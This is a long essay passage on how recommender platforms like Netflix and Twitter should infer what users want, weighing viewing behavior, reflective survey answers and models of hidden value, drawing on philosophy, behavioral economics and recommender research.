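The two records in Yellin's example are compatible. A person can think a documentary is the best thing they saw all year and not want to watch it again next week. One Variety reader plays "fluff tv in the background on repeat" but watches something good once, with full attention. Another says they would happily watch more five-star titles if Netflix had them. Plays or hours watched would be a misleading measure of either reader's preferences.

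Neil Hunt, then Netflix's chief product officer, had a different complaint about stars. According to Business Insider's *Netflix will kill its 5-star rating system in favor of 'thumbs-up, thumbs-down'*, he said people act as critics and rate a film's quality instead of how much they enjoyed it. Someone who has fun with a bad film may give it two stars, and the system then treats it as a film they hated. This is a reason to ask a better question, and Netflix's announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, gives another. It says many members were confused about what stars were for, because ratings on shopping and review sites contribute to a public average. With thumbs, people understood that they were teaching the system their own tastes.

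In 2016, Netflix tested thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members and got three times as many ratings, a 200% increase. What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings* gives a lower figure, twice as many, and explains that choosing between three, four and five stars makes people think too much. Both figures measure how often people gave ratings. Netflix's announcement doesn't report results for how much members watched, how much they enjoyed it or whether they stayed.

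Netflix kept using the old star ratings, and members could directly remove a title from their home page by giving it a thumbs-down. The company also replaced the predicted star rating beside each title with a "% Match" score, which it said came solely from analyzing the member's viewing habits and behavior. Netflix had given more weight to viewing, but it had also found a way to collect more explicit feedback.

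### The queue in *Everybody Lies*

Business Insider's *A former Google data scientist explains why Netflix knows you better* recounts an example from *Everybody Lies*, a 2017 book by the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz. When Netflix let people queue films for later, they chose wartime documentaries and serious foreign films, but rarely clicked on them when reminded a few days later. Stephens-Davidowitz concludes that people "were consistently lying to themselves". He says Netflix stopped asking what they wanted to watch in future and recommended what similar users had watched, after which customers visited more often and watched more.

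Netflix's own accounts support the general direction but not all of the details. In August 2013 Amatriain wrote that members were adding millions of items to their queues each day, and he listed those additions among the data Netflix could use for recommendations. Stephens-Davidowitz quotes the same engineer as saying that the algorithms know you better than you know yourself. In 2015 Netflix still asked new members to pick titles they liked at signup, because it had no viewing history for them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credit personalization with more viewing and fewer cancellations, but they attribute this to years of work on many algorithms and report no test of dropping the queue.

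"Lying" is also too strong a word, because a person who saves a documentary on Monday may sincerely intend to watch it and then choose something else on Friday. The Quickflix records suggest that plans and viewing differ only slightly on average, which is hard to reconcile with people consistently deceiving themselves.

### Repairing the record

Defenders of behavioral data can accept that raw records contain errors and still want to correct them with more behavioral data. A click may be an accident, and a play may end after five minutes. Netflix decides which half-watched titles to offer again by looking at where the member stopped, how long ago, on which device, and what they have watched since. Hours watched also need correcting. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that counting hours gives far too much credit to long television series, while counting distinct titles probably favors films too much.

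Shared accounts are harder to fix. Netflix lets a household create up to five profiles, but many profiles still have several users. Young children watch the same film over and over, which can badly distort the recommendations for everyone else. Netflix responds by recommending a mix of titles that covers the whole household, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt concede that this works less well than separate profiles. They hope to learn to credit each viewing to the right person. They also want to weaken the feedback loop by adding some randomness to recommendations, which would show how members respond to titles the system would not otherwise offer.

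Compulsive use is the most difficult case, because the person does choose the next episode every night. A defender can give more weight to canceling a subscription, deleting an app or setting a time limit, which are still behavior but are often more deliberate than a click. Netflix does this to some extent by relying on cancellations. But a strong habit can also keep people subscribed, so a low cancellation rate does not show that they are glad they spend those hours watching.

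Under Gul and Pesendorfer's test, surveys can also be useful, but only if they help predict behavior. Suppose two groups of members watch the same number of hours, but only one group says it regrets the time. If 3% of that group cancel the next month, compared with 2% of the other, the answers help predict cancellations, and a system that aims at retention should use them. If 2% of both groups cancel, the answers don't improve the prediction, and the system should ignore them. A member who regretted every evening but never canceled would then keep getting the same recommendations.

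## The case for trusting considered judgment

Defenders of considered judgment hold that what people conclude on reflection should take precedence over what they do on impulse. On this view, a platform that learns a member regrets every evening of viewing should change its recommendations, even if the member never cancels and the regret doesn't predict anything they will do.

Ruth, an invented viewer, is a harder case. She adds documentaries to her list every week because she would like to be the sort of person who watches them. She has watched about twenty over the years and enjoyed none. Her survey answers match her list, but she watches nearly all comedies.

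### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as keep scrolling through a feed. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act, and a second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to be one's will.

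Suppose a man in bed at midnight wants to keep scrolling and also wants to sleep. He wants the desire for sleep to win, but he keeps scrolling. Frankfurt's example is an unwilling drug addict, who can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. A second man has the same two desires and scrolls for just as long, but never considers which should win. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a term he also applies to all non-human animals, young children and some adults. A third man scrolls compulsively and is delighted to. The platform's log would be the same for all three, so the platform would have to ask each man which desire, if any, he wants to win.

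In one respect, Ruth is closer to another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients but doesn't want to take the drug. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), wanting a desire to be effective implies already having it. The midnight scroller already wants to sleep, and closing the feed would help them act on that desire. But Ruth may not want to watch documentaries, only wish that she did. If so, a feed full of them would leave her as bored as before.

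Frankfurt also needs a reason to give second-order wishes final authority, since people could have third- or fourth-order volitions too, an objection raised in lecture notes from Pomona College. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more emphasis on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with one side of a conflict between wishes. By that standard, the midnight scroller's wish has authority if he holds it without reservation, while Ruth's has less if she half suspects that her ideal is silly.

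### What a better-informed self would want

Other writers rely on the preferences people would have under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that people's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version in 1986 that works more like advice. He asks what a fully informed, clear-thinking counterpart of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

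A fully informed Ruth would already know everything in the documentary, so she would have little reason to watch it herself. She could still want the actual Ruth to watch it, which is why it helps to ask what she would advise rather than what she would choose for herself.

These accounts do not always favor what people say. An informed Ruth would remember how the last twenty documentaries went and know whether the next one would be different. She might well advise the actual Ruth to stop listing them. A survey answer is good evidence of an idealized preference only if the person already knows most of what their informed counterpart would.

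### When choices and preferences part

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) frame the question in terms closer to what economists can measure. They distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and identify five conditions that make the two more likely to differ, all of which can occur in a feed.

| Condition | Example from saving and investing | Counterpart in a feed |
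|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Keeping the employer's default plan | Letting the next episode start |
| Complexity | Choosing among 8,454 mutual funds | Choosing from a huge catalog |
| Limited experience | Saving for a first retirement | Judging what years of nightly scrolling will do |
| Marketing by others | Paying high fees for a well-branded index fund | Picking a film for its thumbnail |
| Costs now, benefits later | Putting off saving | Putting off a documentary |

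The evidence is especially clear for passive choice. At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Laibson (2010), one of the paper's coauthors, gives rounded figures for a typical firm: 40% participate when they must sign up, 50% when they only have to check a box, 70% when they must choose one way or the other, and 90% when enrollment is automatic. All four rates reflect people's choices, and Laibson asks which one shows the normative preference. Autoplay raises the same problem because a viewer may watch the next episode without having chosen it over anything else.

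Limited experience is less of a problem when choosing films than when choosing pensions, because viewers find out the same evening whether they enjoyed a film. But they learn much more slowly how a viewing habit is harming them.

Beshears and colleagues would give self-reports "some standing" because the reports reveal something about a person's goals and values, but they do not take them at face value. In the United States, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed to quit in the past year, stopping for at least a day. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Those who didn't may have sincerely wanted to save but procrastinated, or they may have given the answer they thought they should.

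Because no single method is reliable, the paper recommends combining self-reports with five other methods. One is to estimate a model of behavior that includes people's biases and then remove the biases. In the earlier example, without present bias, the documentary brings Ruth more benefit than the action film, 8 units to 6. But if she finds documentaries dull and remembers little of them, a documentary might bring her only 2 units now and 1 later. The action film would then be better for her even without present bias, 6 units to 3. Being a person who watches documentaries may also be worth something to Ruth in itself, but only she could say how much.

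Another method gives more weight to experienced choices. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had their cards for at least four years, which suggests that many of the early fees were mistakes. By this measure, Ruth's twenty dull documentaries are evidence against her list. Experience is a poorer guide for the midnight scroller, because repetition can strengthen a habit as well as help someone learn. The remaining methods use choices people make without a default, averages across many people, and the recommendations or choices of experts and well-informed consumers.

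Beshears and colleagues want governments to give advice that people are free to ignore when these measures tend to agree, and to withdraw when they conflict. Under the same rule, platforms would have good grounds for nudging a user whose regrets, instructions and failed attempts to cut down all agree, but poor grounds for nudging Ruth.

### The view in recommender research

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, object to ignoring what users say whenever it disagrees with what they do. They ask whether a recommender is feeding users' "better or lesser selves". They also repeat a point Neil Hunt of Netflix made in a 2014 talk, that measuring how much people watch cannot show whether they get value from the service or are addicted to it.

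When a user says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case recommendations based on behavior will work well. Or the user may be dissatisfied with their behavior and want to change it, in which case those recommendations will reinforce it. Ruth does not quite fit either description. She knows that documentaries bore her and has no complaint about her comedies, but she would like to have different tastes.

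For people who want to change, Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest recommending steps they can manage. They describe a system for saving energy, built by Starke and colleagues, that puts the difficulty of each measure and the ability of each person on a single scale, called a Rasch scale. In the standard Rasch model, the chance that a person of ability a takes a step of difficulty d is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

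The chance is 50% if ability and difficulty are equal, and 12% if the step is two units too hard. Switching off the lights is an easy step, and buying an efficient washing machine is a harder one. For Ruth, a 20-minute film about octopuses might be within reach and a three-hour history of the Thirty Years' War well beyond it. Trying the short film risks 20 minutes of her time, and if she comes to enjoy such films, she will have acquired the taste she wished for.

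Considered judgment is difficult to turn into a number that a system can maximize. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue among executives at an invented company. One executive would combine engagement with an occasional question about whether users are doing what they most want to do, given their options. A colleague would ask users to look back over their activities and rate how close each came to what their ideal self would do. Researchers have since tested a similar idea, feeds built on ideal preferences. The company's ethicist would take guidance from similar users with more life experience, or from a philosophy or religion that the user chooses.

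Ruth's feed would depend on which executive won. If the system asked her during a comedy, she would say she was doing what she most wanted, and the system would recommend more comedies. If it used ratings by her ideal self, it would recommend documentaries. If it relied on what older viewers like her regret, it might recommend comedies again, because those viewers may have given up on documentaries without regret. The ethicist adds that regret is an imperfect guide because a person might have regretted the alternative even more. Lyngs and colleagues conclude that there are few decisive arguments for any one measure, but that equating preference with clicks or time spent is clearly worse than some of the alternatives.

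### The premises, and what a statement expresses

The case for considered judgment can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. What people tell a platform on reflection expresses a preference about what to watch.
2. That preference is stable, and does not depend on when or how someone asks.
3. When the preference conflicts with what the person does, the preference has more authority.
4. A recommender should follow whichever has more authority.

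If all four are true, a recommender should follow reflective statements over behavior whenever they conflict.

Ruth's case casts doubt on the claim that reflective statements express preferences. When she says "I want to see more documentaries", she may mean that she would choose them for her own evenings, knowing what they are like, which is a preference. She may mean that she would like to be a person who chooses them, which is an ideal. Or she may be reporting a norm, that educated people ought to watch them, without much wanting to follow it.

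| What the statement expresses | Likely reaction to a month of documentaries | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | Glad to have watched them | More documentaries |
| An ideal | Bored, but pleased to have tried | Easier steps, or another way to reach the ideal |
| A norm | Relieved when the month ends | No change |

Ruth's statement expresses an ideal, and ideals deserve some weight because people make large sacrifices for them and often feel their lives go better for it. But documentaries may not be the best way for Ruth to reach hers. If she wants to be someone who understands the world, a weekly podcast might do more for her than a film she turns off after half an hour.

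A conversation might distinguish these meanings where a one-tap survey cannot. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes the reference interview, in which a librarian treats a patron's first statement as provisional and often misleading, then asks questions until the underlying need is clearer. An interviewer could ask Ruth which documentary she last enjoyed, or whether she would still list documentaries if she could never mention them to anyone.

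### Whether there is a stable preference to find

Better questions will uncover a stable preference only if Ruth has one. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that people often do not. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They say these economists picture each person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they find no basis in psychology for such an agent.

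In one experiment, students who received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it does not show which figure is wrong. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. This result is awkward for anyone who trusts what users queue over what they watch, because the workers' plans still depended on how they felt when they made them.

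Perfect reasoning might not make a person's choices consistent. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would bring, but those facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth giving up for health. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no reasoning error by also picking whichever is more prominent.

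The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can conclude that he would rather have the fruit. Infante and colleagues respond in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror. If he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which moment reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

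*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different reply. It defines corrected preferences by consistency among a person's attitudes instead of by a process of reasoning. Economists would look for the smallest change that makes someone's aims, beliefs and choices fit together. That removes the inner agent, but several changes may be equally small. Ruth would become consistent if she watched the documentaries, gave up her ideal, or stopped believing that documentaries were the way to reach it.

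The objection is strongest when someone is weighing goods as different as health and pleasure. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy supply. A platform can test whether a user's answer is stable by asking the same question at different times. If the midnight scroller says at breakfast, at lunch and while scrolling that he wants to stop by midnight, the objection gives little reason to doubt his answer.

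If his answers vary, the platform can still adopt a rule, such as using the answer he gives in the morning. Infante and colleagues allow economists to tidy inconsistent data in this way, as long as they do not claim to have found the person's hidden preferences. Sugden himself proposes instead to judge institutions by the opportunities they give people.

### Acting rationally against one's own judgment

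Even a stable judgment can be a poor guide to what a person has reason to do. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argued this in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000). *Acting rationally* (2019), a discussion of the article, retells her example of Emily, a chemistry doctoral student who feels dissatisfied and unmotivated but judges that she should continue. Her feelings are a response to good reasons for leaving, because the program does not suit her. Quitting is therefore sensible, even though she does it on impulse and thinks herself irrational for it.

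The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a stronger claim from Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, that following one's best judgment can be seriously irrational when acting against it would be only trivially so.

Ruth may be like Emily. When she turns off a documentary, she may be responding to a real flaw, such as an hour of padding around ten minutes of information. She ignores that evidence when she judges that she should watch more documentaries.

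Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, object more generally to accounts like Frankfurt's that identify a person's real self with reflection or higher-order volitions. They argue that moral praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an action fit into the whole personality. Beliefs and desires count for more if they are deep or conflict little with the rest. If the same test applies to viewing, Ruth's taste for comedy could represent her better than her ideal does, because it may shape her friendships and her sense of humor, while her ideal shows up only in her list.

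A defender of considered judgment can answer that a fully informed Emily would have told the actual Emily to quit. Arpaly's example would then count against treating people's current judgments as final, but not against the accounts of Harsanyi and Railton. This is a good defense of the philosophical theory but a weaker defense of surveys, which collect only people's current judgments.

Arpaly also does not advise people to act against their best judgment. *Acting rationally* explains that someone who took that advice would be changing their judgment about what was best. This limits how Ruth can use the objection when deciding what to watch, but it does not limit a platform in the same way, because a platform can compare her statements with her viewing from the outside.

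The example also assumes that Emily's feelings respond to good reasons, which is not true of every impulse. The midnight scroller may keep going only because another post always appears. A platform could look for this difference. If Ruth gives up on badly made documentaries much sooner than on good ones, her reluctance is partly a response to the films. But if people scroll just as long through posts they rate as worthless, their scrolling is weak evidence of what the posts are worth to them.

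*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) takes the middle position that a person can rationally hold two best judgments at once and act on the less comprehensive one. Ruth could judge that a comedy is best for tonight and that more documentaries would be best for her life as a whole. The platform would still have to decide which judgment to follow when recommending something for her to watch tonight.

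### From authority to recommendations

Even if a user's reflective judgment has more authority than their behavior, it does not necessarily follow that a platform should act on it. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, a libertarian executive calls it disrespectful to override people's present desires to serve an inferred ideal.

One answer is that a platform has to put something first. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make this argument about a cafeteria, where the director has to give some food the most prominent place. A platform can put a documentary first and still leave the comedies one row below. Beshears and colleagues describe a similar role when they compare a good adviser to a doctor whose patient is free to ignore the advice.

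It also matters whether the user asked for the change. If the midnight scroller tells the app to close at midnight, the platform is following his instructions when it closes. Ruth has only filled a list and answered some surveys. A row of documentaries that she ignores takes up a little space on her screen, while replacing her comedies would take away evenings she enjoys.

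## The case for inferring a value behind both signals

Other researchers think a film has some value to a person that neither logs nor surveys record directly. They treat both viewing and survey answers as distorted evidence of that value, and try to infer it from the two together. Ruth's list probably exaggerates how much she would get from a documentary. Her viewing might understate it, if she starts most documentaries when she is tired.

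Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, do this with two scores for each film and viewer. Enrichment is what the viewer gets out of the film, and temptation is its pull at the moment of choosing. Choices and ratings mix the two in different proportions:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

They assume that f is larger than c, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, which are close to the typical values in their simulations. A documentary has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating of 6.5, and a comedy has a choice score of 5.5 and a rating of 4.5. Solving the two equations gives the documentary an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and the comedy an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 6. The viewer would pick the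 comedy because its choice score is higher, even though its enrichment is half the documentary's.

The answer depends heavily on f. If f were 0.5, the same scores would imply an enrichment of 12.5 for the documentary and 2.5 for the comedy. The method estimates both weights from data, but Anwar and colleagues set f to 1 when they tried it on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. That setting makes a rating a pure measure of enrichment, and anyone who thinks people rate films as critics would reject it.

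To choose a recommendation, a platform needs to know more than an item's value. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The researchers' method therefore also considers how likely the viewer is to accept a recommendation and what they would do otherwise. Suppose the alternative is worth 2. A documentary worth 8 that the viewer accepts 20% of the time yields 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 on average. A comedy worth 4 that they accept 70% of the time yields 3.4, so it is the better recommendation even if the platform cares only about enrichment.

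### An impulsive and a reflective system

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host can't tell whether the guest wants more chips or hopes that someone will take the bowl away. A platform that tracks how people scroll has the same problem. The paper assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading them rather than from pursuing profit.

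In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while system 2 is reflective and looks ahead. Each item has one value for system 1 and another for system 2. If the value for system 1 is above zero, the user continues to the next item, whatever system 2 would prefer. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account the time system 1 is likely to waste.

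| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested |
| W | What the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes |
| q | Chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested |
| p | Chance that an item appeals to system 1, or its "moreishness" |

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) = 2 items on average and gains v − W = 1 from each, for a total of 2. Once it has lost interest, system 1 keeps the user going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items bring system 2 nothing, and each costs W. The expected totals for a session are:

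items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Now suppose the platform starts favoring clips that end on a cliffhanger, which raises p from 0 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The average session grows from 2 items to 3, but its value to the user falls from 2 to 1.

| p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

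In the last row, system 2 would expect a loss of about 0.33 from a visit, so the user stays away. The threshold is p = 2/3, where the user watches four items and gains nothing. If a platform kept raising p, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey" and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

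The platform could also have lengthened sessions by improving its content. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 2/3, the average session again grows from 2 items to 3, but its value rises from 2 to 3.

Moreish content isn't always worse for the user, because what grips people may also be good. Suppose that v = 2 + 2p. At p = 0.5, the user watches 3 items and gains 3, more than at p = 0. At p = 0.8, they watch 6 items but gain only 1.2. Engagement therefore tracks the user's gain over the first part of this range but not afterwards.

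Engagement can mislead even when system 1 has no influence. Two short instructional videos worth 3 each give a net value of 4. If the platform replaces them with a padded series of four videos worth 1.5 each, viewing doubles and the net value halves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it is either more moreish or, as here, holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item.

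The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, a point of view the three researchers adopt openly. It therefore assigns no value to any fun system 1 has after system 2 loses interest. Someone who doubts this assumption will interpret the table differently, since the extra item at p = 0.5 might be a pleasure that the user's reflective side undervalues.

### What a platform can learn from its data

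A platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at other evidence, starting with who visits. People have different alternatives to scrolling. Suppose two users both have v = 2 and q = 0.5, but one has W = 1 and the other has W = 1.5. At p = 0, both visit and watch 2 items each. At p = 0.5, the user with the better alternative (W = 1.5) expects a net value of −0.5 and stays away, while the other watches 3 items. A platform that tracked only visitors would count this change as a success because their average session length rose from 2 items to 3, even though the number of visitors halved and total viewing fell from 4 items to 3.

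A visit is still a coarse signal because it shows that System 2 expects to gain something, but not how much. The user with W = 1 keeps visiting at p = 0.6, though each session is worth only a quarter of what it was at p = 0.

Surveys can supply some of the missing information, but platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so the paper proposes using the answers to learn when to trust engagement. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction for cooking videos but lower it for celebrity gossip, the platform can keep using watch time for cooking and give it less weight for gossip. It can also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. When p and q are equal, longer sessions are worth more to users only if an average item is worth more than twice what they could have gained elsewhere.

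A platform could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they do spend. At p = 0.5, people would say 2 items but consume 3. This gap measures moreishness, but it is a poor target to minimize because a platform that nobody visits also has no gap.

Experiments with the platform's design can also help. If many people leave when the platform suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these conclusions depend on the designer's prior assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which the data cannot provide.

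### Tying value to one button

Ranking particular posts with these clues requires estimating what each one is worth. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, made such estimates at Twitter for notifications that recommend tweets, using three days of data from millions of users. They assumed that a user either valued a notification or did not, and that this could not be observed directly. They then chose the "See less often" button as their anchor, the one signal whose meaning they would assume, and took it that nobody presses the button on something they value.

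Few people press the button, but how often they press it after another action helps estimate whether they valued the notification. Suppose 1% of people who open a notification press the button, and half of the opened notifications were unwelcome. Only people with an unwelcome notification press it, so 2% of that group must do so. If the rate among people who also retweeted is 0.2%, then 0.2/2, or 10%, of the retweeted notifications were unwelcome and users valued the other 90%. This estimate doesn't require deciding in advance what a retweet is worth. The figure of one half is a guess, but a different guess would not change how the actions rank.

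The calculation works only if retweeters with an unwelcome notification are as likely to press the button as others who opened one. A wrong assumption of this kind can badly distort the results. An early version of the Twitter model left out any link between opening a notification and pressing the button, and most kinds of engagement appeared to make it less likely that the user valued the notification. People usually look at something before they judge it, so those who engage press the button more often simply because they have seen more. Adding the link changed the results dramatically.

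| Action | Chance the user valued it, without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 32% | 65% |
| Watch a video | 25% | 77% |
| Linger over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |
| Reply | 57% | 93% |

The final model can also capture combinations of actions that a simple weighted sum would miss. When a user spends a long time in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen, there is a 91% chance that they valued the notification, compared with 64% after a click from inside the app, where the user already was.

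The correction is sensible, but Milli and colleagues accepted the final model largely because its results matched their expectations, for instance that almost any engagement should count in a notification's favor. They recommend checking such a measure against survey answers but do not report doing so. The 93% for replies is a reason to check, because some people reply out of anger, and the model will count their replies as signs of value unless angry people press "See less often" more than others do.

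The method also needs a rough estimate of how often people open notifications they value. To get one, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They warn that the estimate can be wrong if the algorithm was built to attract clicks, because people may click more on its choices without valuing them more.

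### Reading value from the timing of return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, keep the two systems but look for value in what happens after a session ends. They object that visiting is all or nothing in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, so a platform may discover the problem only after the user has quit. In their own model, every session raises the rate at which the person comes back, through an impulsive effect that fades quickly and an effect of real value that fades slowly. The rate of visits at any moment is:

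rate = μ + the sum, over past sessions, of a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

Here μ is the person's base rate and s is the time since the past session. Through impulse, the session triggers an average of a₁ extra visits, and b₁ is how fast that effect fades. The equivalent numbers for value are a₂ and b₂. This is a Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely.

Suppose s is in days, with b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, the values in most of the paper's simulations. A gripping session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, while a useful one has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. The table shows how many visits per day each session adds to the base rate.

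| Time since the session | After a gripping session | After a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session eventually triggers an average of 0.5 extra visits directly, so a platform that only counted return visits would rate the two sessions equally. To infer their value, it would need to look at when those visits occur.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visits will separate the two effects if they fade at different rates. The proof also requires that the platform already has a good description of its items, that sessions vary enough, and that what the platform shows does not depend on the timing of the user's past visits. Real feeds often violate the last condition because they update after each visit.

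All of the paper's tests use simulated users who behave as the model assumes. In these tests, recommendations based on the method's estimates reached the highest value possible. Recommendations based on engagement achieved little more than half of that, even when the user's impulsive and reflective tastes conflicted only slightly. But the method could not tell the tastes apart when the two effects faded at the same rate. It also needs a great deal of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that much data. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if their tastes really are alike.

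### What behavior alone cannot show

The proof shows that a platform can separate a fast effect from a slow one. Calling the slow one "value" is a further assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inferring what a person wants from behavior requires some assumption like it. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit the behavior, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces exactly those actions.

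A man who scrolls past midnight may be doing what he wants, giving in to temptation, or acting out of habit, without wanting anything. Each explanation can predict every tap, so watching him for another year would not show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. One of the shortest explanations is that the man wants to do exactly what he does and always succeeds, since it requires little more than a description of his behavior. The observer can also take any sensible explanation, reverse every desire in it, and add that the man always pursues the opposite of what he wants. The new explanation fits his behavior equally well and is hardly any longer.

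These results depend on measuring program length in a reasonable programming language. The paper only conjectures that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, on the grounds that a sensible explanation has to include many separate facts about human bias.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) has a related theorem about people who misjudge their own experiences. Suppose a viewer enjoys 60% of a channel's videos but remembers half of the disappointing ones as good, and so counts 80% as good. An unbiased viewer who enjoyed 80% would make the same choices, so an observer who saw only the choices could not tell which viewer was biased.

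Surveys have the same problem, because answering a question is also behavior. An answer is evidence of value only if the platform assumes something about how people answer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Each of the methods above relies on at least one such assumption.

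| Method | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | System 2 decides whether to visit, and its interests are the user's | People open the app without deciding to |
| Milli and colleagues | Nobody presses "See less often" on something they value | People press it for other reasons, such as having seen enough for one day |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Value brings people back for longer than impulse does | A habit lasts just as long |
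| Anwar and colleagues | Ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do | People rate films to seem cultured |

Researchers can disagree about these assumptions even when their models are similar. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the user decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 controls only how long they stay. If so, starting a video is better evidence of value than the minutes watched. But Kleinberg and colleagues describe a version of their model in which users pick from a menu and a thumbnail can trigger system 1. Starting a video may then be an impulse, and a log of clicks and minutes is consistent with both accounts.

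This result does not justify a return to clicks and watch time, because reading a preference directly from a choice also requires the normative assumption that people choose what they want. That assumption is reasonable when someone picks a film for a free evening, but less so when they watch a fortieth clip after midnight. Hidden-value methods at least let a platform make different assumptions about different actions.

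### When people return out of habit

Habit is the most serious problem for methods that rely on visits. Someone may open an app in every supermarket line without expecting to enjoy it. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit to future work, though they cite research by Allcott and colleagues suggesting that it may play a major role in overuse. Agarwal and colleagues say their model does not cover long-term addiction. If a habit takes weeks to fade, their method would attribute the visits it causes to value, and the platform would then recommend more of whatever built the habit.

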